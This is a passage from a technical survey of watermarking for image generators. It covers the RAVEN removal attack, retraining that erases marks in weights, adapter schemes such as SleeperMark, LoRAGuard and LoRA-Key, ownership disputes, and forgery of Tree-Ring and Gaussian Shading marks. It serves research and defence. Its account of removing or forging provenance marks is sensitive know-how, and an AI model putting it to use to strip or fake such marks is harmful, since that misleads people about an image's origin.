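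The wording of the request hardly affected how much of the DwtDct message survived. A user who only wants to restore an old photograph could therefore erase its watermark by accident, and a company could not prevent this by blocking suspicious phrases. Yang and colleagues did find C2PA data in all 100 outputs they sampled from each company. A picture redrawn by such a service may lose the message identifying its original maker but gain a record of the service that redrew it. As long as that record stays attached, it still helps people tell whether the picture is artificial.

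### RAVEN: the same scene from a slightly different place

RAVEN, an attack presented at the CVPR conference in June 2026, appears to defeat even marks in the starting noise, which had looked like the best defence against regeneration. It was designed by researchers at Michigan State University and at MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university whose team won the 2024 contest. RAVEN renders the scene as if the camera had moved slightly, while keeping the subject, colours and textures close to the original. Earlier attacks tried to reproduce the same picture without the mark.

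A viewer hardly notices the shift, but most detectors rely on each part of the signal being in a particular position. Gaussian Shading fails after a small rotation for the same reason. In the 2024 contest, Shamshad and colleagues found that a slight sideways shift was enough to hide a Tree-Ring mark. RAVEN combines this misalignment with redrawing, which also replaces part of the signal.

MBZUAI's *The watermark that wasn’t there* (2026) tests a removal attack on 15 schemes, including Tree-Ring, Stable Signature, Gaussian Shading and StegaStamp. The attack reduced average detection of marks embedded during generation and tied to a picture's content from nearly 100% to roughly 2%, and reduced bit accuracy for messages added after generation to about 50%. It takes about six seconds per picture and requires no knowledge of the scheme. The closest competing attack takes about five minutes and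 leaves visible flaws.

The university says only that RAVEN scored better on quality than nearly every other attack in the comparison. It is describing its own researchers' work, and RAVEN is not among the attacks in WARP, so the figures still need an outside test. The principle is plausible, though, and it weakens the case for relying on marks in the starting noise. A detector could try to realign the picture first, as GaussMarker and MaXsive do for simpler changes, and undoing a shift is easier than recovering detail that the model has redrawn.

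### Better marks and more modest aims

One response is to train watermarks against the edits they are likely to undergo. An and colleagues found that including blur and rotation in the training of Stable Signature's extractor made the mark more resistant to both, but slightly reduced picture quality. They suggest adding regeneration to the training as well. WARP offers some support for this approach. Among the marks it tested that are added after an image is generated, the two most resilient were Robust-Wide and StegaStamp. Robust-Wide was trained to survive edits that users request in words. StegaStamp's robustness comes with a much greater loss of picture quality.

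Zhao and colleagues' theorem limits what training can achieve, since no decoder can read a signal that the noise has hidden completely. But current detectors fall well short of that limit, so a better decoder could still recover more of a mark without the mark having to be more visible.

Marks in the starting noise avoid much of this trade-off between strength and visibility. In WARP, Gaussian Shading changed FID by −0.09 and MaXsive by +0.14, differences too small to matter. Patterns that a model adds to the latent, such as AquaLoRA's, also survived mild regeneration better than Stable Signature did. An and colleagues propose putting two different marks in one picture, because an attack that removes one may leave the other. That would help against attacks that work on only one kind of mark, but RAVEN's reported results cover both kinds.

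The other response is to accept weaker watermarks. Zhang and colleagues argue that strong watermarks are impossible, but they still see uses for weak ones. A weak mark can help developers keep generated pictures out of their training data, make misinformation more expensive or inconvenient to produce, and help trace pictures that people share without trying to hide their origin. For these purposes, the mark only has to survive ordinary handling, such as compression, resizing and modest cropping, and many recent schemes do this well.

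However, ordinary editing increasingly involves redrawing. When a user asks an image model to brighten a photograph or remove a stranger from the background, the model may redraw the whole picture. A watermark that doesn't survive this will disappear from many pictures whose owners never meant to remove it, so even a weak watermark increasingly needs to survive at least a redrawing that closely reproduces the original.

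## Keeping a mark in published weights, 2024 to 2026

Someone who holds a model's weights can remove the watermark from the model itself, leaving every later picture unmarked, whereas redrawing removes it from one picture at a time. They can retrain the model on new pictures, prune it by setting small weights to zero, merge it with other models, or replace the part that carries the mark. None of this requires knowledge of watermarking. A mark can also disappear by accident, because hobbyists retrain models to learn a style, merge them to blend two styles, and prune them or round off their weights to save memory.

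The owner also has fewer defences than a company that serves its model. She can't limit or detect attempts to remove the mark, and she can't repair it in copies that people have already downloaded.

### Retraining a marked decoder

Stable Signature needs only 100 training steps to write a message into the VAE decoder, which suggests that a little more training could erase it. In *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) confirmed this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 by training the decoder further, which removed the mark while the pictures kept their quality.

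Wu and colleagues attacked a generator marked in a similar way, without access to the owner's detector. They report that their best attack reduced bit accuracy to 47.92%, which is no better than guessing. The best run using retraining alone left about 64% of the bits correct, and accuracy came near 50% only when they blurred the finished pictures and then sharpened them.

At 64% accuracy, about 31 of the 48 bits match, which is still too few to detect the mark in a single picture, because a false positive rate of one in a million requires 41. A random message would match in 31 or more places about 3% of the time. A majority vote over many pictures may not help either, because Wu and colleagues retrained the generator towards one unrelated message, so the same bits may be wrong in every picture.

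Retraining also seems to have reduced image quality more than Wu and colleagues suggest. In one series of runs, the two that left 64% and 68% of the bits correct had an FID of about 43, while the two that left 79% and 89% correct had an FID of about 14 (lower is better).

### A mark that appears only on request

AquaLoRA puts its pattern in every picture, so each step of training on unmarked pictures tends to weaken the mark. SleeperMark, by Wang and colleagues, makes the pattern depend on a trigger, a secret string that the owner places at the start of a prompt. The trigger makes the picture carry a multi-bit message, and without it the model should behave like the original.

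The first stage of training, much like AquaLoRA's, turns the message into a fixed latent pattern, δ. The detector, however, passes the finished picture through the VAE encoder and reads the message from the resulting latent. Training penalises wrong bits and visible changes but includes no simulated edits, because earlier work suggested that marks written and read in the latent survive common edits anyway.

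In the second stage, the message and its pattern stay fixed while the U-Net learns two things at once. Let G(y) be the latent that the marked model produces from a prompt y, G_0(y) the latent that the original model produces from the same starting noise, and s the trigger. For any prompt, the aims amount to

G(y) ≈ G_0(y)

G(s + y) ≈ G_0(y) + δ

The same pattern has to appear whenever the trigger is used, whether the prompt is for a dog or a castle. This makes the model more likely to link the pattern to the trigger rather than to anything in the scene.

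An earlier scheme, WatermarkDM, also used a trigger but made the model produce one particular stored picture. Wang and colleagues argue that a model memorises such a picture much as it memorises a new subject, so subjects learned later compete with it for the model's limited capacity. They expected a trigger to last longer if its effect did not depend on content.

Their test supports this. The Naruto retraining erased AquaLoRA's message in fewer than 100 steps. It took about 800 steps to make WatermarkDM's stored picture unrecognisable, and SleeperMark's bit accuracy was still close to 100% after 1,600.

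However, the test favoured SleeperMark. The Naruto captions don't contain its secret trigger, so no example trained the model to respond differently to it, whereas every example conflicted with AquaLoRA's mark. The result is therefore good evidence that ordinary customisation won't erase SleeperMark by accident, but weaker evidence that the mark would survive someone who has discovered the trigger and can train the model to ignore it.

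Pictures that a SleeperMark model makes without the trigger carry no message, so the owner can't use the mark to trace ordinary pictures found online to the model or to label them as artificial. SleeperMark can still help her recognise a copied model behind a website, but she must be able to send the model prompts, and a service that rewrites prompts might remove the trigger.

### Adapters that people add and subtract

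Many creators publish only a LoRA, or adapter, which other people attach to a public base model. A mark in the base model doesn't protect the adapter, because anyone can attach it to an unmarked copy of the same base.

People also combine adapters in ways that disturb a mark. They add several to mix styles, and they sometimes subtract one. For example, subtracting an adapter that has learned to produce unwanted content can make the base model less likely to produce it. Subtraction reverses the sign of every change the adapter makes, including those that carry a mark. In *LoRAGuard*, Lv, Xiahou and colleagues (2025) planted a conventional trigger in an adapter and found that it almost never worked after they subtracted the adapter.

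Their solution is to include two trigger responses with opposite signs, which they call Yin and Yang. In simplified form, the published adapter is

ΔW = ΔW_task + ΔW_yang − ΔW_yin

Adding the adapter to the base model W gives W + ΔW_task + ΔW_yang − ΔW_yin, and the Yang trigger works because its response has the right sign. Subtracting the adapter gives W − ΔW_task − ΔW_yang + ΔW_yin, so the Yin trigger works instead. The owner tries both triggers, and can also tell from the one that works whether someone added or subtracted the adapter. In tests on Stable Diffusion, the Yang trigger produced a simple cartoon style and the Yin trigger a striped puppet style.

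To prepare the responses for merging, Lv and colleagues trained them with other adapters, which they call shadow adapters, attached to the base model. They randomly switched some of these off during training so that the responses wouldn't depend on any particular combination. For a new base model with no published adapters, they used random noise with the same mean and variance as the weights of existing adapters, which worked about as well as real ones.

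With three other adapters attached, the Yang trigger produced the right style in 97.2% of pictures made from text, and the Yin trigger in all of them. The success rate stayed close to 100% with six other adapters, twice as many as in training. The mark also survived up to 100 passes of retraining on about ten pictures, and even pruning that visibly degraded the generated pictures.

These percentages come from people judging 36 pictures, so 97.2% means one picture failed. Even a perfect score on 36 pictures is compatible with a true success rate of about 92%. The retraining was also mild, because the new pictures belonged to the adapter's original task and required little change to the model.

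LoRAGuard gives a yes-or-no answer and carries no message, so it can't distinguish between thousands of creators unless each has a different trigger and style. Lv and colleagues didn't compare it with AquaLoRA or report how often people would see the expected style in pictures from an unrelated model. A thief can disable the mark by clipping values at each denoising step, but in the researchers' test this also ruined the adapter's ordinary pictures.

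### Marking every picture an adapter makes

To make a picture found online traceable to an adapter, the adapter has to embed a message in the images it normally generates. One could add AquaLoRA to a finished style adapter, but the two may interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues designed AuthenLoRA to learn the style and a 48-bit mark together.

AuthenLoRA borrows AquaLoRA's fixed latent pattern δ and its way of writing a message into an adapter, ΔW = A S B, with a small network that turns the message into the diagonal of S. Each training step takes the latent of a picture in the desired style, adds δ and mixes in noise ε. If z_t is the noisy latent without the pattern and z'_t is the one with it, the two losses are

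L_wm = ‖ε_(θ+ΔW)(z'_t) − ε_θ(z_t)‖²

L_style = ‖ε_(θ+ΔW)(z'_t) − ε‖²

The first is AquaLoRA's prior-preserving loss, whose target is the base model's prediction. The second's target is the true noise, as in ordinary training on marked pictures. Training starts with the first loss alone. Once bit accuracy has exceeded 75% in three consecutive checks, the weight on the second rises gradually until the two losses have equal weight.

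The two losses favour somewhat different predictions. At equal weights, the best prediction is the average of the two targets, which moves the adapter's output partway back towards the base model's look. The tests showed no loss of quality from this, with an FID of 68.3 with the mark and 69.0 for an adapter that had learned only the style.

Shi and colleagues also taught the detector to return 48 zeros for unmarked pictures, by using such pictures in a fifth of its training. The detector wrongly flagged 1.15% of unmarked pictures when a string of all zeros or all ones was counted as unmarked. That rate is far too high for a large platform, but requiring a match with a registered message should lower it greatly. A typical message has about 24 zeros, so an all-zero result matches it in only about half the places. The provider would only need to avoid messages made up mostly of zeros.

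Across four styles and subjects, AuthenLoRA's bit accuracy was 98.85% on unedited pictures and 95.25% after edits, compared with 93.59% and 89.38% for AquaLoRA. If errors are independent, the gap would be much wider for tracing a picture to one user out of a million, which would succeed for about 89% of AuthenLoRA's unedited pictures and 18% of AquaLoRA's.

Training style and mark together explains only part of this. When Shi and colleagues trained the two as separate adapters and combined them afterwards, bit accuracy was still 96.1%. They also extended the adapter to more of the U-Net's layers, which raised bit accuracy from 57% with the attention layers alone to 93.7% with the whole transformer blocks, and to 98.7% when they included the residual blocks, which handle texture.

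These extra layers make the file larger. At rank 320, the file takes up 413 megabytes, much more than most adapters people share. Rank 64 reduces the file to 83 megabytes but lowers bit accuracy to 94.8%. At rank 32, accuracy falls to 58% and the message is nearly unreadable.

Shi and colleagues then changed the adapter in three ways. Bit accuracy stayed at 95% when they set the smallest 70% of its weights to zero. Further pruning raised FID sharply, so a thief who removed the mark this way would also spoil the style. Rounding the weights to as few as four bits did almost no harm. Accuracy was still above 90% after they merged the adapter with five style adapters from Civitai. At exactly 90%, assuming independent errors, a detector looking for a known message would find about 90% of unedited pictures, but tracing a picture to one of a million users would succeed for only about 4%. They report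 no test of training a marked adapter further.

AuthenLoRA has to be trained again for every adapter, which takes more than 15 hours each time according to measurements by Wang and colleagues, the designers of LoRA-Key. Their scheme gives each creator one watermark adapter with a 48-bit message, which she can add to everything she publishes:

W = W_0 + α ΔW_style + γ ΔW_key

W_0 is the base model, and α and γ set the strengths of the style and the mark. Training the key takes 4.8 hours, and attaching it to an adapter takes about two minutes. Protecting ten adapters therefore takes 5.1 hours, compared with 154 hours for AuthenLoRA. A platform with many creators would still have to train a key for each one, whereas AquaLoRA needs no training for a new message.

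The key learns its latent pattern with the same prior-preserving loss as AquaLoRA. To keep the mark from disturbing content, training also computes a second loss, L_sem, which measures how far a recognition network's description of the marked picture has moved from its description of the original. Each loss has a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. With g_wm for the gradient of the mark's loss and g_sem for that of L_sem, the program removes the part of the first that lies along the second:

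g_proj = g_wm − (⟨g_wm, g_sem⟩ / ‖g_sem‖²) g_sem

Suppose there are only two weights, with g_sem = (1, 0) and g_wm = (−3, 4). The program drops the −3, which leaves g_proj = (0, 4). A small step along g_proj changes the mark's loss but, to a first approximation, leaves L_sem unchanged.

This idea is sensible, but it guarantees less than Wang and colleagues suggest. Their optimiser, AdamW, rescales the gradient separately for each weight and mixes in earlier gradients, so the resulting step may conflict with g_sem again. The projection is also designed to protect the content of the training pictures and doesn't account for adapters that a creator adds later, so it can't ensure that the key won't interfere with them.

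The ablation test is inconclusive. Wang and colleagues report that updates from different adapters pointed in almost the same direction without the projection (cosine similarity close to 1), and that the projection brought the similarity close to 0. But independently trained updates with millions of numbers would normally be nearly perpendicular, so the high starting value needs an explanation. The researchers show better pictures with the projection but don't report FID or bit accuracy without it.

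LoRA-Key's overall results are nevertheless strong. Bit accuracy was 98.2% with adapters for particular subjects and almost 100% with adapters for styles. FID rose from 17.5 to 18.7 for subjects and from 18.1 to 20.6 for styles. AquaLoRA reached about 86% bit accuracy, but part of LoRA-Key's advantage may come from an easier task, since each key carries only one message, while a single AquaLoRA adapter must learn to carry any message.

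Bit accuracy fell gradually as more adapters were merged, from 98.2% with one to 94.4% with five. At 94.4%, if bit errors are independent, the mark would still identify the creator among a thousand in about 87% of unedited pictures, but among a million in only about 25%. For six adapters from public sites, attached one at a time, accuracy averaged 96.1%.

Reusing the same key may also make the mark easier to remove. A creator who adds it to ten adapters publishes ten files with a common component, and an attacker who compares them might be able to estimate that component and subtract it. Lv and colleagues tried and failed to statistically separate the mark from the style in a LoRAGuard adapter, but they didn't have several adapters with the same mark. The LoRA-Key experiments don't include an attack that compares adapters.

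### What a fair retraining test has to state

The table brings together the main results for the four schemes. Percentages are bit accuracies except for LoRAGuard, where they are success rates.

| Scheme | Message | Mark in ordinary pictures | After merging | After retraining | AquaLoRA in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleeperMark | Multi-bit | No | – | Near 100% after 1,600 steps | Unreadable before 100 steps |
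| LoRAGuard | Yes or no | No | Near 100% with six others | Survived 100 passes through about ten pictures | No comparison |
| AuthenLoRA | 48 bits | Yes | Above 90% with five others | No test | 93.6%, against 98.9% |
| LoRA-Key | 48 bits | Yes | 94.4% with five adapters in all | No test | About 86%, against 98–100% |

The LoRA-Key paper reports that the key survives "downstream fine-tuning", but its test added the key to three public models that other people had already developed from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Bit accuracy was 91% to 94%, which shows that the key works on customised models. The test didn't cover someone downloading a marked model and training it further, which is how AquaLoRA lost its message in the Naruto test.

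Lee and Cho set out what a comparison of retraining attacks would need. A study should state exactly which weights the attacker trains, towards what goal, on what data and for how long. It should also say whether the part that adds the mark is still active and which detector reads the mark. The owner's key, detector and threshold should stay as they were before the attack, because an owner checking a suspect model won't be able to adjust them to that attack. Researchers can also report results with a new threshold, but separately.

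Common methods of customisation change different parts of a model, so counting the trained weights isn't enough. Full retraining can alter the whole generator, while a LoRA adds a limited change to selected layers. Textual Inversion teaches the model a new word for a subject and leaves the generator's weights alone, so a mark in those weights should remain. Lee and Cho also want studies to compare attacks whose resulting models match in picture quality and in how well they learned the new task. Otherwise, a mark may appear robust only because the attack barely changed the model, or fragile only because the attack ruined it.

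They propose three conjectures for such tests. The first is that a mark's survival depends more on whether retraining changes the parts that produce it than on how many weights change. The Naruto test suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. AquaLoRA and SleeperMark both put their marks in the U-Net, but the same kind of LoRA training erased one mark and not the other. What the model learned from the new pictures evidently mattered too. This fits another conjecture, that survival depends on the combination of method, goal and strength, so no single measure, such as the number of steps, can rank the attacks.

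The remaining conjecture is that retraining can make marks in the starting noise harder to recover. Retraining can't erase a key that isn't in the weights, but it can change how the model turns noise into pictures. An owner who runs her original model backwards on a picture from the retrained one may then recover the wrong noise. To find the cause of a failed recovery, Lee and Cho suggest generating and reversing pictures with every combination of the original and retrained models. Such failures matter mainly when the user keeps the marking step, since anyone with the published weights can skip it and start from ordinary noise.

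By these standards, the Naruto test is the most informative of the four schemes' experiments, because it put three marks through the same retraining and specified the model, the data, the LoRA's rank and the number of steps. According to Lee and Cho, *SleeperMark* also reports that its mark persisted after DreamBooth training, which teaches a model a particular subject, and after ControlNet was added. LoRAGuard's retraining on ten familiar pictures is a much weaker test. *RoMa* (Xie, Min and colleagues, 2025) also presents a mark designed to withstand fine-tuning, but ranking it against the others would require a shared test.

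Almost all these results come from the schemes' own designers, and schemes tend to score lower in later papers than in their own. This happened to AquaLoRA and then to AuthenLoRA, whose bit accuracy was 98.9% in its own paper but between 94% and 95% in LoRA-Key's. The tests used different styles and base models, so the lower scores don't prove that anyone set up a rival scheme badly, but small differences between papers are hard to trust.

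Most of the tests also used early versions of Stable Diffusion. SleeperMark's tests included DeepFloyd-IF, which denoises pixels directly. LoRA-Key's included the larger Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-α, which replaces the U-Net with a transformer, the kind of network that many newer image generators use. After edits, bit accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.9% on Stable Diffusion XL and from 99.2% to 99.1% on PixArt-α. A mark in an adapter can therefore work without a U-Net, but the tests on these two models didn't include merging or further training.

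## Proving ownership and forging marks, 2023 to 2026

Suppose a creator's mark survives retraining, and her detector recovers 47 of her 48 bits from pictures on a rival's website. She still has to convince a judge who has no reason to trust her detector or her account of when she chose the message.

The date matters because a detector reads some string of 48 bits from every picture. Anyone who picks a message after seeing the picture can match all 48 bits, or can try random keys until one passes the threshold. The usual false positive rates hold only if the claimant fixed the key in advance.

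Even with the key fixed and chance ruled out, the judge has to consider other explanations for the match. A forger may have copied the mark, or the rival may have trained his own model on her published pictures without having her weights. *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* showed that a GAN can learn a mark from its training pictures. A diffusion model might do the same. Her message in his pictures would then show that the two models are linked, but not that he copied her weights.

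In *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works* (2003), Adelsbach and Sadeghi formally defined what an author has to show: that she created an original, that the disputed work is similar to it, and that nobody created a similar original earlier. A watermark is evidence only of similarity, because it suggests that the disputed work derives from the marked one. Proving creation requires other evidence, such as source files or, for an image generator, presumably training records and earlier versions of the weights.

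### Two marks in one picture

*Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?* (Craver, Memon and colleagues, 1997) showed that a rival can derive a second watermark from a picture that already has one. A mark that nobody can remove therefore does not settle an ownership dispute, though early designers had assumed it would. The method became known as the ambiguity attack. It works against schemes like that of Cox and colleagues, in which the detector compares the marked picture with the original.

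Let O be the owner's original and w_1 her mark. She publishes

O' = O + w_1

The rival subtracts a mark of his own, w_2, and presents the result as his original:

F = O' − w_2

Comparing the published picture with F now gives exactly w_2, so his mark appears to be in it. His mark also appears in the original that she never showed to anyone, because

O − F = w_2 − w_1

If each mark has 10,000 random values of +1 or −1, the detector's sum for w_2 on this difference is about 10,000, give or take 100. Her mark shows up just as strongly in his false original, so the two sides have the same evidence, although he never removed anything.

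Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja concluded in *Digital Image Watermarking* (1998) that proving ownership requires that removing the mark visibly damage the picture, and that the owner hold a copy in which nobody else can find a mark. Detectors that work without the original make the second requirement easier to meet, but a rival may still find a pattern that occurs in the picture by chance and claim it as his watermark. The paper's remedy is a standard generator that turns a short seed into a random pattern, so that a claimant can choose only the seed.

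Trained detectors give a dishonest claimant much more freedom. He supplies a network with perhaps millions of weights as well as a message, and he could train the network to find that message in any pictures he chooses. An owner therefore needs to register the detector along with the key.

*Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019) pointed out that the same problem affects marks in a network's weights. The scheme of Uchida and colleagues, which reads the message with a secret matrix, is easy to forge. Someone who holds the finished network can draw a random row for each bit and, if the row gives the wrong value, reverse the sign of every number in it. This quickly produces a matrix that extracts the forger's name without error, and the weights don't have to be changed.

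With current watermarks, a rival can add a second mark. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026), detectors found the attacker's mark every time when the attacker and owner used different schemes. Detection was usually as good when both used the same scheme, though it fell to 69% for one scheme, WAM. *Attention to Neural Plagiarism* (2026) describes a picture in which a new Tree-Ring mark and the original were both readable. Min and colleagues had considered it an advantage of WaDiff that its message survived the addition of a second one. This helps with tracing a user, but in an ownership dispute it leaves two valid marks and no way to tell which came first.

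### Fixing the date

An owner can settle the dispute by proving that her key is older. She computes a commitment to the key, the kind of sealed record that Adi and colleagues proposed for their secret labels. Nobody can work out the key from the commitment, and she cannot later open it to reveal a different key. A time-stamping service then certifies that the commitment existed on a given date. The rival in Craver's attack can construct his false original only after the marked picture is public, so his date will be later.

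Adelsbach and Sadeghi build a full procedure on this idea. An author commits to the original, the mark and the key, and obtains a time-stamp for the commitments together with the marked version. In a dispute, each side gives the judge a zero-knowledge proof that its committed mark is present, without revealing the mark or the key. If both proofs succeed, the side with the older time-stamp wins. The key must stay hidden because anyone who learned it in court could use it to erase the mark from other copies.

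An alternative is to compute the mark from the original with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A rival then can't choose a mark first and work back to a matching original. Adelsbach and Sadeghi consider time-stamps safer. They report that other researchers broke one of Craver's one-way constructions by trial and error because its false positive rate was too high.

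The older time-stamp does not prove authorship, however. If two thieves both claim a picture, the one who registered it first wins, and the real author may not know about the dispute. Adelsbach and Sadeghi call this the conclusiveness problem. Their solution brings every possible author into the dispute, but they knew of no robust example of the kind of watermark it needs.

The owner of a stolen model can also produce the version from before she added the mark. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that a thief who took the marked model has no such version unless he first removes her mark. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the same test. This test is much weaker for AquaLoRA, because a thief could train the message away and present the result as his unmarked original.

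### Looking inside the suspect model

Some schemes leave the model's pictures unmarked and test the model itself. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Diffusion Models via the Watermark Diffusion Process*, teach a model a second, hidden generation task. At each training step the network learns to remove noise from an ordinary picture and also from a watermark picture mixed with a fixed trigger b:

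x̃_t = γ x_t + (1 − γ) b

Here x_t is the noisy watermark picture, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it remains in the mixture. To extract the watermark, the owner generates from random noise as usual but mixes the trigger b into the network's input at every step. The marked model then draws an apple icon in one version and handwritten fives in another. Without the trigger, it generates ordinary pictures.

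A marked model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, reproduced the icon almost perfectly, with an average SSIM of 0.998. An unmarked model given the same treatment scored 0.029. Learning the icon raised FID on ordinary pictures from 5.49 to 5.74, and learning the fives raised it to 6.10.

To decide whether a suspect model is a copy, Peng and colleagues compare two similarities to the icon: μ_s for the extracted pictures and μ_c for copies of the icon with added noise. Their paper states the hypothesis to be rejected in two contradictory ways. The version that fits their conclusion is that the model is not stolen:

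H_0: μ_s ≤ μ_c

The owner rejects H_0 when the extracted pictures are significantly closer to the icon than the noisy copies are. The reported probability of such a result under H_0 is below 10^−324, the smallest number their computer could represent. This isn't the probability that an independently trained model would pass the test, because the figure shrinks as the owner extracts more pictures, and the test compares them with noisy icons instead of with the output of many such models. Extracting an apple icon would still be very strong evidence, provided the owner had registered both the icon and the trigger beforehand. Peng and colleagues also generate the trigger from a secret key, which makes it harder for a dishonest claimant to search for a convenient one.

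Storing the weights with half as many bits had almost no effect on the mark, and adding random noise to the weights removed it only when the noise also badly damaged the model's ordinary pictures. Further training was more effective, and the test failed after the researchers retrained all the layers with a fifth as much data as they had used to embed the mark. When they counted only extracted pictures with an SSIM above 0.8, the mark lasted until they used half as much data. This rule may be reasonable, since a model that wasn't copied should produce no such pictures, but the owner would have to announce it before the test.

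Yang, Peng and Jia (2024), in *Embedding Watermarks in Diffusion Process for Model Intellectual Property Protection*, place the mark halfway through generation. Up to a chosen step t_A, they train the network to predict a mixture of ordinary noise ε' and a watermark pattern x_A, scaled by a constant K:

ε'' = γ ε' + (1 − γ) K x_A

An examiner generates a batch of pictures, stops at step t_A and averages them. Their varied content largely cancels out, leaving the watermark's outline, which a program compares with the registered one. By the end of generation, the pattern should have disappeared from each picture. The method doesn't rely on a trigger, which a thief could discover and train away. The experiments used small collections, such as handwritten digits and faces, and don't show whether the method would work on a model the size of Stable Diffusion.

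The main practical difference between ownership checks is the access they require.

| Check | What the examiner needs from the suspect | What the owner supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Message in every picture (AquaLoRA) | Finished pictures | Detector and message |
| Triggered message (SleeperMark) | Replies to chosen prompts | Trigger, detector and message |
| Message in the weights (Uchida and colleagues) | The weights | Secret matrix and message |
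| Watermark diffusion process | The weights, or control of the network's input at every step | Trigger and watermark pictures |
| Mark at an intermediate step | Half-finished pictures from one step | Step number and outline |

A website that sells pictures returns only the finished images, so an owner would probably need a court order to run either of the last two checks, and may need other evidence to get that order. These checks suit a model whose weights are already public, or a dispute where both sides give their files to an independent expert.

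### Estimating a fixed pattern

A watermark is not good evidence of ownership or artificial origin if other people can produce it. Forgery means putting someone's watermark on a picture that their model did not make. It can make a real photograph look artificial, or make a user seem responsible for a picture she never requested. Cao and colleagues add that a trusted mark can make false information more credible.

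The simplest approach exploits marks that barely change from picture to picture. In *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024) averaged many marked pictures and subtracted the average of unmarked ones. Averaging blurs the scenes into grey but preserves any fixed pattern. They found that Tree-Ring leaves a faint ripple in every picture, even though its key is in the starting noise. When they added the estimated ripple to unmarked pictures, Tree-Ring's detector accepted all the forgeries at a false positive rate of 1%, even when the estimate came from only five pictures.

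Averaging did little to remove marks that adapt to each picture. When Yang and colleagues tried it, the detectors for HiDDeN, RivaGAN and Stable Signature still scored above 0.95. Yang's team didn't test AquaLoRA's fixed pattern.

For fixed patterns, the researchers suggest giving each user several marks. When the collected pictures carried three different Tree-Ring keys, subtracting the estimated pattern left the detector with an AUC above 0.7, compared with less than 0.2 for a single key. Using several keys therefore hinders the attack but doesn't prevent it.

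### Copying the starting noise

*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes two attacks that need only one marked picture and no access to the provider's model or detector. Both use a public model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, to estimate the picture's starting noise. One then alters an existing picture so that a detector would recover similar noise from it, and the other generates a new picture from the estimated noise. The table gives the share of forgeries that passed as genuine, at a false positive rate of one in a million for Gaussian Shading and 1% for Tree-Ring.

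| Provider's model | Gaussian Shading, altered picture | Gaussian Shading, new picture | Tree-Ring, altered picture | Tree-Ring, new picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on anime | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 89.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 99.5% | 99% | 96.8% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 93.4% | 84% | 87.5% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 65.6% | 23% | 12.8% |

Gaussian Shading's detector traced every forgery it accepted to the user, among 100,000, whose picture the researchers had copied. The attack worked best when the provider's VAE behaved like the public model's, but it also often succeeded against PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1, which other developers trained from scratch with a different kind of network. Keeping a model secret therefore protects these marks less than their designers assumed.

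The altered pictures lost quality. In the runs behind the table, their PSNR was only about 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of 25 brightness levels out of 255. Müller and colleagues attribute much of this to slightly shifted edges and think the pictures often still look good. Generating a new picture avoids the problem because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

Gaussian Shading's encryption doesn't stop the attack, because a forger can copy the signs in the noise without decrypting them. The low false positive rate doesn't help either, because it applies to pictures made without any knowledge of a marked one. Müller and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds, but forged pictures matched the key about as well as genuine pictures did after compression or added noise, so a threshold that rejected the forgeries would also reject those genuine pictures.

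Averaging 5,000 pictures forged the Tree-Ring watermark in at least 90% of cases but never forged Gaussian Shading. Müller and colleagues attribute Gaussian Shading's resistance to its use of a new key for each picture, so the result may not hold if a provider reuses a key. They didn't test the pseudorandom code of Gunn and colleagues, which might resist copying somewhat better because it tolerates fewer errors.

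### One picture is enough for many added marks

Watermarks that a separate program adds to finished pictures have a similar weakness. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) trained a network, without using any real watermarks, to score clean photographs higher than ones with artificial waves, lines and noise. Given one marked picture, the network can identify faint changes that would make the picture look cleaner. Those changes approximate the watermark, which the researchers then transferred to other pictures.

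| Watermark | Bit accuracy, forged from one picture | Bit accuracy, average of 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIN | 100% | 100% |
| MBRS | 83% | 91% |
| Video Seal | 83% | 59% |
| TrustMark | 61% | 61% |

The share of bits that must match for detection depends on the message's length. MBRS carries 256 bits, so a detector needs 65% to match for a false positive rate of one in a million, and MBRS's 83% is far above that. TrustMark's 61% is well below the 74 matches out of 100 that Kazempourradi and colleagues required.

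Video Seal's encoder produces a different pattern for every picture, which defeats averaging, but its decoder mostly ignores the picture and accepts patterns made for others, so a mark can still be copied from one picture to another. The output of TrustMark's decoder seems to depend on the picture as well as the pattern. Souček and colleagues therefore recommend training decoders to reject marks from other pictures. Some of them helped design Video Seal, which makes their criticism more credible.

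### Tying a mark to its picture

A detector that checks whether the mark belongs with the picture would address both kinds of copying. *SemBind* (2026) does this for marks in the starting noise by binding them to what the picture shows. Noise copied from a picture of a diving cat should then fail the check on a picture of the moon landing. But the check may not stop a forger who uses a picture of a similar subject, and a genuine picture may lose its mark when an editor changes the subject. Tying the mark more closely to the content increases the number of harmless edits that will break it.

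*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) argues that a forger without the provider's model cannot avoid a minimum amount of distortion, and bases a defence on that limit. This is consistent with the lower success rates of forgery attacks against FLUX.1. The limit should matter less when the provider uses a public model or one closely related to it, because the forger can then estimate the noise much more accurately.

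Digital signatures can help, but only if they cover the picture's content. A signature lets anyone with the public key confirm that the holder of the matching secret key approved a message. Inside a watermark, it would stop an outsider from inventing a valid message but not from copying one. To prevent copying, the provider would have to sign a summary of the picture's content, which the detector could recompute from the picture it examines. That summary has to stay the same after compression and cropping but change when someone substitutes another scene. The signature also has to fit in the watermark. A common type takes 512 bits, which is too long for a 48-bit mark but would fit in the pseudorandom code.

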